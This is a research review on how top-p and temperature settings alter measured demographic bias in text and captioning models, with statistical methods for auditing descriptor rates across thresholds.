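Liu and colleagues tested CodeGen-6B at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The score barely changed between 0.1 and 0.3 and peaked at 0.8 for every type of adjective in the prompts, whether insulting or flattering. The flat stretch would be expected if the nucleus usually held a single token at those thresholds. The peak at 0.8 is similar to BLIP's peaks at 0.7 and 0.8, and the same arithmetic could produce it. Liu and colleagues published the results only as a chart, without token probabilities, so the explanation is untested here as well.

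The resemblance is limited because the code prompt requires an ethnicity, so the model cannot sensibly complete it while leaving a default group unnamed. "White" is common in the completions that Liu and colleagues list, appearing in six out of ten for "sporty people". BLIP, which was not prompted about race, never used the word for a White person at the settings tested.

Later studies of generated code varied temperature. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the largest shift, with CodeLlama-70B's bias score rising from 28.50 percent at a temperature of 1 to 65.19 percent at 0.2. No single temperature gave the lowest score for all the models in that study. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found a smaller effect in ordinary models, whose bias rate fell from 0.51 to 0.43 at higher temperatures, though code quality also fell. The reasoning model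 Qwen3-8B hardly changed. Lower temperatures raise such scores when the biased completion is already the most likely one, but a race word is usually not the most likely choice in a caption.

### Newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are far behind current models, so the size of their shifts is mainly of historical interest. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) varied top-p in seven newer models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They wrote pairs of English sentences about Nepali society, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it. For the top-p test, they used 405 pairs and set p to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 1.

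In one test, the models rated their agreement with each sentence in a pair from 0 to 100. The share of pairs in which the stereotype received the higher rating rose from 0.364 at p = 0.3 to 0.414 at 0.85 and above, an increase of about 140 of the 2,835 judgments from all seven models. Randomness could explain this increase even if a wider nucleus does not bring out hidden prejudice. The models preferred the stereotype in fewer than half the pairs, and adding randomness to such ratings tends to push the share towards one half. It also breaks ties, which Pandey and Chhetri count as unbiased.

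In the other test, the models continued the first six tokens of a sentence. Between 74.0 and 75.1 percent of the continuations counted as stereotypical at every value of p. But the published definition counts a continuation as stereotypical only if its similarity to the stereotype exceeds 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 74 percent of the continuations had met that definition, the average similarity would be at least 0.52, but the reported average is 0.222. The rate must therefore have been calculated with some other rule, so the result is weak evidence that p has no effect on the stereotypes in generated text.

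Other recent tests compare only a few settings or vary something other than p. *Position* (2026), a paper on failures in fairness evaluation, compared two decoding settings on texts about Christian and Muslim men and women. The more random setting, with a temperature of 0.7 and p = 0.95, changed the rate of stereotyped keywords by between −0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. These changes are small, but the overall rates for Christian men and Christian women were only 1.4 points apart (8.0 and 6.6 percent), so a 2-point shift in one group could reverse their order.

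Larger effects appear in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) kept temperature and top-p fixed and tested three such models under 24 combinations of other controls, such as how many tokens the model fills in at once. The questions described two people and often gave too little information to choose between them. Every model's bias score changed by more than 40 percent across the combinations, and the model that ranked as most biased also changed. One of the models, Dream, often failed to answer in the required form at the fastest settings, which makes its scores there less reliable.

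Saito and colleagues then trained the models to be less biased. The average bias fell, but much of the dependence on the setting remained. After one form of training, LLaDA ranked anywhere from first to third of the three models, depending on the combination. A model whose bias has been lowered at one setting may therefore still compare poorly with other models at another.

Some rankings are much more stable. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, compared a temperature of 0 with the temperature each developer recommends. None of its 11 models changed significantly, and their order stayed nearly the same. The test had models choose between two answers and did not compare their treatment of social groups, so it does not contradict the reversals in free text. It suggests that sampling settings affect a choice between fixed answers less, when the model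 clearly favors one, than they affect open-ended text.

Accuracy can also depend on the threshold. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on questions from three datasets at 11 values of p from 0 to 1, and varying p alone changed accuracy by up to 8 percent.

### From the tone of a sentence to the mention of a group

The prompt "The Muslim man was regarded as" already contains the descriptor, so completions differ only in how they describe the man. A captioning model receives a picture with no such word, and a descriptor rate measures how often the model adds one. The percentages from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo therefore cannot be used to estimate how much p changes descriptor rates.

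The direction of the effect can also differ. In the text experiments, the gaps between groups were largest at low thresholds, where the model wrote its most predictable text about each group. In BLIP's captions, the gap in race mentions nearly vanished below p = 0.5, because the most predictable caption describes a shirt and doesn't mention race. Lowering p could thus make the same model, captioning the same pictures, look more biased in an audit of tone and less biased in an audit of descriptors.

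The reversal between religions does not appear in the BLIP results either, where the groups stayed in the same order at all five thresholds. A reversal could still occur in principle if one group has a single likely descriptor and the other has several less likely synonyms, as with the invented insults above.

The text experiments are a closer guide to how favorably captions describe people. Here the picture acts as the prompt, since it shows a member of the group whether or not the caption says so. Zhao and colleagues compared the tone of captions for lighter- and darker-skinned people but did not vary p. Captioning the same photographs at different values of p could show whether the small differences they found grow, shrink or change sign. The shifts might be smaller than GPT-2's, because a picture limits what a caption can plausibly contain, whereas almost anything can follow "was known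 for".

Akyürek and colleagues also suggest a text test that more closely resembles a descriptor rate. The prompt describes a situation without naming a group, as in "Math is difficult for", and the researcher counts the gendered words that the model adds. Like a captioner, the model is free to mention no group. Running such prompts across the full range of p would test whether the threshold affects how often a text model names a group in the same way as it does in BLIP's captions.

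## GPT-4o mini and other vision-language models: results that held across settings

Some measures of bias keep their direction when the threshold changes, unlike the ranking of religions in GPT-2's sentences. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images, at five top-p thresholds. At all five, the model's stories about Black people were more alike than those about White people, and its stories about women were more alike than those about men.

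Homogeneity bias is a model's tendency to portray members of one group as more similar to each other than members of another group are. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments found that people often see other groups as more uniform than their own. A set of stories can show this bias even if none of them contains an insult or a racial descriptor.

### How Lee compared the stories

The faces came from a database of computer-generated portraits, arranged in sets that share features and an expression but differ in perceived race. Lee chose 15 sets of men and 15 of women and took two faces from each, one that raters saw mainly as Black and one that they saw mainly as White, for a total of 60. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 stories of about 50 words for each face at each setting. The settings were top-p at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

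The analysis had four steps:

1. Convert each story into a numerical vector with a separate language model, the encoder.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of stories within each of the four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women). A value near 1 means that the encoder represents the two stories almost identically. With 750 stories per group, there are 280,875 pairs per group and about 1.1 million in all.
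3. Rescale the similarities at each setting to a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a mixed-effects model, which separates the difference between groups from differences between particular faces.

For race, the model is:

similarity = baseline + race gap + adjustment for the two face sets + remaining variation

The adjustment is needed because two faces that look alike may lead to similar stories regardless of race. A second model replaces the race gap with a gender gap.

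Each gap is measured in standard deviations. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a race gap of 0.42 means that about 62 percent of the time, two random stories about Black people are more alike than two random stories about White people. With a gap of 0.085, the figure is 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if there were no gap.

| Parameter varied | Value | Race gap (Black minus White) | Gender gap (women minus men) |
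|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.41 |
| Top-p | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature | 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.47 |
| Temperature | 2 | −0.057 | 0.26 |

The gender gap hardly depended on p. The race gap grew fivefold between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 and then fell by more than half. Of the 20 gaps, only the race gap at a temperature of 2 was negative. Stories about all four groups grew more varied as the temperature rose to 1.5, then became more alike at 2. Many of the stories at 2 were probably nonsense, because a temperature that high gives tens of thousands of unlikely tokens a real chance of being selected. If so, the reversal is weak evidence of how the model portrays people.

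### Which of these changes to trust

OpenAI's default is 1 for both temperature and top-p, and Lee changed only one of them at a time. The table's runs at a temperature of 1 and at p = 1.0 should therefore have sampled from the same full distribution. The gender gap was 0.43 in both, but the race gap was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other.

That 0.09 difference is about 50 times the standard error of 0.0018 that Lee reports for each of the two race gaps. The standard errors are too small because each story belongs to about 749 pairs, and the mixed-effects model treats those pairs as largely separate evidence. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the runs. Either way, a race gap of 0.085, 0.052 or −0.057 is too close to zero to establish a direction by itself.

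The other check compares the most predictable settings. A temperature of 0 always selects the most likely token, and p = 0.2 does the same whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2. The two settings should therefore give similar stories, yet the race gap was 0.33 at a temperature of 0 and 0.085 at p = 0.2. Lee concludes that lowering top-p can reduce racial homogeneity bias, but notes that raising the temperature seemed to reduce it too, which is puzzling because the two changes have opposite effects on randomness. The result at a temperature of 0 makes the conclusion about top-p doubtful.

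The rescaling in step 3 makes gap sizes harder to compare. If stories about Black people have an average similarity 0.02 higher than stories about White people, the race gap is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.10 and 0.4 when it is 0.05. Part of the growth between p = 0.2 and 0.8 could therefore come from a change in the standard deviation of the similarities.

The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of p. A heading in Lee's results section states that homogeneity increases with top-p, but the sentence below it reports that similarity decreased, "as expected". The sentence is almost certainly right, because a higher p lets the model choose from more words. The mixed-effects results also support it. At p = 0.2, the choice of faces accounted for 57 percent of the variation in similarity left after accounting for the race gap, as would happen if the model wrote nearly the same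 story about a face every time. At p = 1.0, it accounted for 9 percent. In the appendix, which lists the gaps, two tables have their temperature and top-p labels swapped.

The direction of the bias is the firmer result, but all ten settings used the same 60 faces, request and encoder. Consistency across them therefore does not rule out a measurement error that they all share. If the encoder places any two stories about women closer together than two equally varied stories about men, a gender gap will appear at every p. The image generator could similarly produce a racial gap if its Black faces look more alike than its White ones.

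High similarity alone is not evidence of stereotyping. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamines a study of how similar different chatbots' answers are. It finds that much of the typical similarity of about 0.7 came from features that any two answers to the same request share, such as topic and length. Lee's comparison between groups largely avoids this problem because every story was a response to the same request.

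### Are the model's choices narrower for some groups?

In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) had six text models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. They tested whether the models might write more uniform stories about Black people because their next-word predictions were more certain in those stories. If so, sampling settings would be an obvious place to intervene.

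They measured uncertainty by entropy, using the 20 most likely tokens at each step:

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 1 when two tokens are equally likely. For GPT-4o mini it was about 0.8, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 74 and 26 percent.

Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people in five of the six models, and stories about women were more alike than stories about men in five. But entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, did not differ significantly between stories about men and women in any model. Racial differences in entropy were small and inconsistent. For stories about Black people, entropy was slightly lower in DeepSeek-V3 but higher in Chocolatine, a smaller model. Lee and Jeon conclude that uncertainty does not explain the bias, and that this is why changing the temperature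 fails to remove it.

A threshold can change descriptor rates differently for two groups with equal entropy, because the rates depend on which word is more likely and entropy does not measure that. Suppose a model chooses between "man" at 0.6 and "asian" at 0.4 for one group, and between "asian" at 0.6 and "man" at 0.4 for another. The entropy is 0.97 in both cases, but at p = 0.5 the first group's captions never contain "asian" and the second group's always do.

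### Captions written with a disability in the prompt

Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, studied captions that describe a person's disability. They gave 15 models 200 realistic synthetic images of people at work and in everyday activities. A neutral prompt requested only a description of the person, and nine others added that the person "may have" a disability, such as a hearing impairment or a learning disorder. Each model wrote 2,000 captions, and the researchers paired each of the 1,800 disability captions with the neutral caption of the same image.

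In one example, the neutral caption described a person working at a computer in a tidy office. When the prompt mentioned a possible mental health disorder, the caption described the same person as seemingly "withdrawn and tense".

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each pair of captions without seeing the image. It judged whether the disability caption added any of three faults:

- speculation about abilities or feelings that the neutral caption did not support
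- a stereotype of struggle or inspiration, such as calling someone brave for doing an ordinary job
- framing the person through pity or deficit, as in "suffers from"

Panda and colleagues ran all 15 models at a temperature of 0 for the main results. They then repeated the test on two of the models at 0.5, with three runs, and at 1. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each fault.

| Model | Temperature | Speculation | Stereotype | Pity or deficit framing |
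|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision | 0 | 75.28 | 10.28 | 13.83 |
| Aya-Vision | 0.5 | 76.44–77.02 | 10.61–11.15 | 14.33–14.89 |
| Aya-Vision | 1 | 78.14 | 11.67 | 15.78 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 | 94.28 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.5 | 94.83–95.30 | 0.30–0.32 | 1.19–1.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 96.03 | 0.39 | 1.33 |

All the scores rose slightly with temperature. For Aya-Vision, stereotypes increased from 185 to 210 captions and pity or deficit framing from 249 to 284, but these increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. Models differed far more from each other, with speculation at a temperature of 0 ranging from 2.72 percent of pairs for GPT-4o to 94.28 percent for Gemma. The wording of the prompt also mattered more than temperature. An instruction to stay factual and avoid assumptions cut Gemma's speculation to 31.94 percent.

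Gemma's figures of 0.30 to 0.32 percent at 0.5 cannot be simple shares of all 1,800 pairs, because five stereotyped captions would make 0.28 percent and six would make 0.33 percent. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture, but the second decimal place is not very reliable. The evidence also covers only two small open models out of the 15.

This test varied temperature, not top-p. Panda and colleagues list no values of p for it, so p probably stayed fixed. If p stayed at 1 with no other cutoff, a temperature of 0 gives greedy decoding and a temperature of 1 gives sampling from the full distribution, which are also the two ends of the top-p range. A score could be similar at both ends and still peak between them, as BLIP's descriptor rates did. The runs at a temperature of 0.5 don't rule out such a peak for top-p, because that temperature doesn't exclude any tokens, whereas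 a top-p cutoff does.

### Qualities of a whole text and the presence of one word

These scores stayed steady, while the share of BLIP's captions that mentioned an Asian person's race ranged from 13 to 37 percent. The difference may come from how much of the text each measure uses and whether the model can leave the group unmentioned, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

A descriptor rate can depend on whether a single word is in the nucleus, while similarity depends on every word in a story. Suppose a text has ten places where a less likely word could change its score, and those words enter the nucleus at thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.95. Raising p by 0.1 then admits the less likely word at about two of them. If a descriptor can appear at only one place, the same increase either admits it or has no effect.

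A higher p made the stories about all four of Lee's groups less alike, so some of its effect on similarity also cancels out in the gap, which is only the difference between groups. By contrast, the descriptor rate for White people in BLIP's captions stayed at zero, so every change in the rate for Asian people changed the disparity by the same amount.

In the disability captions, the prompt states the disability at every threshold, although the model may still ignore it. Panda and colleagues list the principle that a description should mention disability only when it is visible or necessary, but they left it out of the scoring because their prompts introduce disability by design. A descriptor rate measures whether captions mention the attribute at all. A closer parallel to the BLIP experiment would use photographs of people with visible disabilities and a neutral prompt, and count how often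 the captions mention the disability at each p.

Other studies loosely fit this explanation. In the story experiment by Che and colleagues, the share of female protagonists changed by only three points across sampling settings, even though a few words determine a character's gender. English stories usually need "he" or "she", so a low threshold cannot remove gender from a story the way it removed race from BLIP's captions. When the prompt specified the gender, the same text model followed it in 99.9 percent of stories.

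*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Pandey and Chhetri's study of Nepali stereotypes, measures how similar models' whole continuations are to stereotyped sentences and to sentences contradicting the stereotypes, at five values of p. Average similarity to each type of sentence hardly changed with p. This may be partly because the measure is insensitive, since it compares the words in a continuation of up to 200 tokens with those in one reference sentence.

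A bias measure can avoid the top-p threshold by using the model's output probabilities. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five vision-language models, including BLIP's successor BLIP-2, whether the person in a photograph had a given personality trait. They recorded the probability of the answer "Yes" without sampling a token. In every model, that probability differed significantly across ten skin tones for four traits at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.5. Sampling answers at a low threshold could hide such differences if the most likely answer is the same for every group.

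Excluding captions that lack a gender word can make a result look stable. *ViD* (2026), a study of gender bias in vision-language models, used beam search with four beams and scored only outputs that contained a recognizable gender word. Suppose 8 of 80 gendered captions use the wrong gender at one setting, and 4 of 40 do at another. The error rate is 10 percent at both settings, even though the model mentioned gender half as often at the second.

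Short outputs can be sensitive to sampling even in tasks unrelated to social groups. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) had models label the kinds of private information visible in an image. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowered LLaMA 3.2's score from 27 to 21 percent and DeepSeek-VL's from 20 to 12 percent, while Qwen-VL's did not change. Sensitivity to sampling therefore depends on the model as well as the form of the output.

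Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini and the models in the disability audit, which are newer than BLIP and were trained differently, may put more probability on their first choice at each step. Changing the threshold would then affect their output less, whichever measure was used. GPT-4o mini's stories in Lee's study did become more varied as p rose, so the threshold had some effect, but the studies differ in both models and measures, so they can't rule this explanation out.

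To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could apply both measures to the same texts, either by counting racial descriptors in Lee's stories at each p or by calculating the similarity of BLIP's captions within each group. If the interpretation is right, descriptor rates will change more than similarity gaps. The contrast should be weaker in captions than in stories, because one word makes up more of a short caption. At thresholds low enough for BLIP to write nearly the same caption for everyone, the similarity gap would disappear too.

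### Top-p in recent captioning research

Recent studies that vary the decoding method in image captioning have mostly measured caption quality. *AGIC* (2025) combined top-k sampling, top-p sampling and beam search, which raised the CIDEr score on the Flickr8k dataset from 0.19 to 0.73. Beam search contributed most of the improvement.

*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) compared beam search with top-p sampling at 0.9 for detailed captions by BLIP-2. On a quality score called CAPTURE, beam search scored higher on one dataset (46.72 to 43.34), but top-p sampling scored higher on two others (44.07 to 43.51 and 44.40 to 42.13).

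*TPC* (2025) tested a wider range of thresholds, from 0.05 to 1, in a study of vision-language models that describe things not in the picture. Performance declined at high values of p with every correction method tested. These experiments did not count demographic descriptors, so Wolfe and Caliskan's five BLIP runs appear to be the only published test of how top-p changes such descriptors in captions.

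## Measuring the rate across thresholds instead of at one

Wolfe and Caliskan used BLIP to generate one caption per portrait at each of five thresholds. An auditor who repeats the test can reduce the effect of chance by sampling several captions per portrait at each threshold. An auditor who has the model's token probabilities can also calculate the rate without sampling, or sample captions once from the full distribution and reweight them for each value of p.

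### Several captions of each picture

Chance enters a measured descriptor rate in two ways. Other pictures would show other people, and another run on the same pictures would draw other words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources for tests of language models in general. For n pictures with K captions each:

variance of the measured rate = (B + W / K) / n

Each picture has its own chance r of receiving a caption with a descriptor. B is the variance of r across pictures, and W is the average of r(1 − r), the variance between draws for a single picture. Drawing more captions per picture reduces only the W term. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

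Suppose that at p = 0.7, half of 100 pictures have a 10 percent chance of a descriptor and the other half have a 50 percent chance. At p = 0.9, those chances fall to 8 and 40 percent, so the overall descriptor rate falls from 30 to 24 percent. The table gives standard errors in percentage points. Every column except "these 100 pictures" treats the pictures as a sample from a larger set of similar pictures.

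| Captions per picture | Rate at 0.7, these 100 pictures | Rate at 0.7, similar pictures | Change in rate, different pictures at each threshold | Change in rate, same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

With one caption per picture, the standard error is almost as large as the true change of 6 points. Even on the same pictures, the audit would find a change in the wrong direction about one time in seven. With ten captions per picture, the change is more than three standard errors, so the audit would usually detect it.

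Using the same pictures at both thresholds lets the auditor subtract the results picture by picture, which largely cancels lasting differences between pictures. This hardly helps with only one caption per picture at each threshold, because most of the chance variation comes from randomly sampling the captions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models was 11 percentage points with unpaired results and one answer per problem. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging several answers per problem reduced it to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

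Pairing could help less for descriptor rates if raising p admits the descriptor for some pictures but not others, because the change then varies a lot from picture to picture. Pairing also doesn't allow a direct comparison between Asian and White people, since each portrait shows only one person. It can still make an estimate of how much the disparity changes between two thresholds more precise, because each group's portraits stay the same.

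Ten captions of all 597 portraits at five thresholds would make 29,850 captions, but they would not be independent results because many would describe the same portrait. In the example above, 1,000 captions of 100 pictures have a standard error of 2.4 points, but calculating it without accounting for the grouping gives 1.4. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test where many questions concern the same passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles both repeated samples and paired comparisons.

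Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals. In *B-score*, for example, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and seven other models each question 30 times in separate conversations, and repeated the procedure ten times. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70 percent of the time. The standard error of a 70 percent share is about 8 percentage points with 30 answers and less than 3 with 300.

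Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but it changes the rate under study. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. The average score is 67 percent at a temperature of 1 and 75 percent at 0.

### Answers that take one token

When the answer is a single token, the auditor can read its probability directly and avoid the variation between draws. GRAS, the personality-trait test by Malik and colleagues, works this way. They found significant differences between skin tones at all four temperatures when they checked four of the test's 100 traits on 1,440 photographs, with five wordings of each question.

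The check tests whether differences exist but doesn't measure their size. For BLIP-2 and the question "Does the person look affectionate?", the p-value (the probability of differences at least this large if the groups were alike) rose from 0.0001 at a temperature of 1 to 0.026 at 1.5. It is also unsurprising that the differences persisted, because if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, changing the temperature never changes which of two photographs has the higher probability of "Yes".

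A small change in the top-p threshold can change the measured gap between two groups. Suppose a model answers only "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is 0.20 for every photograph of one group and 0.28 for every photograph of another. At p = 0.7, the model answers "No" for everyone. At p = 0.75, it still never answers "Yes" for the first group, but it answers "Yes" 28 percent of the time for the second. An auditor with the recorded probabilities can calculate both results without running the model again.

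*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* directly compares scoring and generating. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for instance, a woman or a refugee, then gave it multiple-choice questions. They scored the model both by the letter it generated and by the letter with the highest log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability). The average standard deviation was 0.020 with generation and 0.013 with log-likelihood.

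This suggests that scoring is steadier, but it is weak evidence about descriptor rates. Sorokovikova and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness, so the extra variation probably came mostly from the model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Their scoring method also keeps only the most likely letter. Applying that rule to captions would give roughly the greedy rate, so an auditor who wants the rate at each p has to keep the probabilities.

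### Adding up every route to a descriptor

In a caption, many different beginnings can lead to a descriptor. The rate for one picture is a sum over all of them:

rate at p = sum of P′(beginning) × P′(descriptor | beginning)

P′ is the probability after the top-p cut. The sum covers every caption beginning that does not yet contain a descriptor, so a caption with two descriptors counts only once. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) covers the general version of this problem, which is to find the probability that a word from a given set first appears at a given step.

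Research on memorization uses the same kind of calculation for a single text. In an example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), greedy decoding fails to reproduce a training text because one of the text's tokens ranks second, while top-k sampling reproduces it with a probability of 16.2 percent.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated how often language models choose each number when asked for a random one. Each number has several spellings, such as with and without a leading space, so Ansari added the probabilities of two spellings. The calculation also multiplied by the probability that the model then stops, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include answers such as "17". A descriptor that the model splits into several tokens needs similar care.

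Ansari could calculate the results for 29 decoding settings from the model's stored scores for each spelling. In a check against 5,000 sampled answers from one small model, the calculated probability of a valid number was 15.0 percent and the sampled share was 14.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Captions are harder because the number of possible beginnings grows with every step. If the nucleus always holds two tokens, there are 1,024 different ten-token captions, and with five tokens there are almost 10 million. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) faced this growth in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* when they mapped the possible continuations of "The player won because". At each step they kept the most likely tokens until their combined probability reached 0.8, with a maximum of 15 tokens.

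For Mistral-7B, the probability of a male term within five tokens was 3.65 percent, and 0.30 percent for a female term. The male-term calculation covered 255,085 partial texts, and building and checking the map took almost seven hours. Gemma-7B needed only 94 partial texts because its probabilities were far more concentrated. Gross and colleagues did not rescale the remaining probabilities, so their percentages are minimums for the full distribution, not the rates that top-p sampling would produce.

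An auditor can also stop before finding every caption and report a range for the descriptor rate. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explores the most probable branches first and adds up the probability of the distinct texts it finds. The paper uses the method to improve answers in mathematics and coding, but it would suit captions too. If the captions found so far have a combined probability of 0.95, and those with a descriptor account for 0.12, the descriptor rate must lie between 0.12 and 0.17.

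The range stays wide when the model spreads its probability over many texts. In a test with GPT-2, Boyd and colleagues estimated the probability that a given token would first appear four steps ahead. With equal computing budgets, the median error was 82 percent of the reference value for beam search and 13 percent for a sampling method.

Their sampling method can be adapted to descriptor rates. The auditor forbids descriptors, samples a caption from the remaining words, and records the probability d at each step that the next word would have been a descriptor. The caption's score is:

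1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

The average score over many captions estimates the descriptor rate. In the constructed example from earlier, 20 percent of group A's captions in the full distribution contain "an", and the descriptor has a probability of 0.60 after that word. Those captions score 0.60 and the others score zero, so the average is 12 percent, which matches the true rate. For the same precision, this method needs about 45 percent fewer captions than counting descriptors.

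### One set of captions for every threshold

Captions sampled once from the full distribution can also yield the rate at every p. Let P(x) be the probability of caption x in the full distribution. Top-p sampling divides each token's probability by S, the combined probability of the nucleus at that step, and makes the caption impossible if any token lies outside its nucleus. The probability of the caption at threshold p is therefore P(x) × w(x), where:

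w(x) = 1 / (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_T) if every token is in its nucleus, and w(x) = 0 otherwise.

The descriptor rate at p is the sum of P(x) × w(x) over all captions that contain a descriptor. Sampling from the full distribution already produces each caption with probability P(x), so the auditor only has to supply the weights. With M sampled captions:

estimated rate at p = (sum of w(x) over sampled captions with a descriptor) / M

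For group A at p = 0.7, the nucleus at each of the two uncertain steps has a total probability of 0.85. The descriptor appears in 12 percent of captions from the full distribution, and each of these captions gets a weight of 1/0.85², or 1.38. The estimated rate is 0.12 × 1.38, or 16.6 percent, which matches the direct calculation. The weights also reproduce the earlier rates of 13.6 percent at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.6.

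This is a standard use of importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. With proper reweighting, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same method for estimating the probability that a model's text has a given property. The published method closest to the formula above, by Boyd and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It samples from a restricted set of words and multiplies by the probability kept at each step to recover a result for the full distribution. None of the captioning audits described so far reports using reweighting.

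Reweighting loses some precision at any single threshold. With 1,000 captions of group A, the standard error at p = 0.7 is 1.4 points with reweighting, compared with 1.2 points for captions sampled directly at p = 0.7. But the same 1,000 captions can be reweighted for every threshold. For the BLIP portraits, sampling 50 captions per portrait from the full distribution would take as much computation as sampling ten per portrait at each of five thresholds, and would give a curve over the whole range of p.

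Comparisons between thresholds also become more precise, because chance affects all the estimates together. In the example, the estimated rate at p = 0.7 is always 1.22 times the estimated rate at p = 0.9, however many descriptors appear in the sample.

### Where the weights become unstable

A caption keeps a nonzero weight only if every token is in the nucleus, so few captions remain when p is low or the caption is long. The table assumes that the nucleus has the same total probability at every step.

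| Combined probability of the nucleus | Survivors per 1,000, 10 tokens | Weight of each | Survivors per 1,000, 20 tokens | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 599 | 1.67 | 358 | 2.79 |
| 0.8 | 107 | 9.3 | 12 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 165 | 0.04 | 27,351 |

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general rule that about exp(D) samples are needed, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Here D is the average logarithm of the weights of captions sampled at threshold p. All survivors in the table have the same weight, so exp(D) equals that weight. An auditor would therefore need about 87 captions of 20 tokens to expect one survivor at a combined probability of 0.8, and many times more to measure the rate precisely.

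In real captions the weights also differ, so a few captions can dominate the estimate. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), importance sampling with too few samples usually underestimates the probability because the samples with the largest weights have not appeared. An auditor could then report a descriptor rate of zero at a low threshold when the true rate is well above zero.

One warning sign is a small effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If ten captions have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is only about 1.4. Another warning sign is an average weight far from 1 across all captions, with or without descriptors, because the true average is exactly 1.

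For a descriptor rate, the auditor can keep the weights smaller by multiplying the per-token ratios only up to the descriptor, since later words don't affect whether the caption counts. If the descriptor is the fifth token, the weight at p = 0.7 is at most 1/0.7⁵, or about 6, however long the caption is.

Sampling a second set of captions at a lower threshold also helps. Captions sampled at 0.9 can be reweighted for any lower threshold but not for a higher one, because raising p never removes a word from a nucleus. Reweighting fails at the lowest thresholds, but so few captions remain possible there that adding up their probabilities directly becomes practical.

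### What token probabilities leave out

Calculating the rate from probabilities requires a list of descriptors in advance. A search for "asian" misses "Korean", and a search for the exact phrase "an asian" also misses "of East Asian descent". Both miss indirect descriptions such as "a woman with dark skin", which an auditor may or may not want to count. Reweighting is more flexible because people can read the sampled captions, decide which ones contain a descriptor, and use the same decisions at every threshold. However, a rare phrase may never appear in the sample.

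Both methods need token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not supply. A partial list is sometimes enough. If a provider returns the 20 most likely tokens and their combined probability is 0.93, the auditor can work out the nucleus at p = 0.9 but not at 0.95.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another difficulty. Ansari found that one such model began with its reasoning marker 99.97 percent of the time, leaving almost no probability for an immediate answer. Ansari therefore turned the reasoning off, so the results may not describe the model's usual behavior. For a captioner that reasons first, the auditor would have to include the reasoning in the sampled text, and the extra length would make the weights far less stable.

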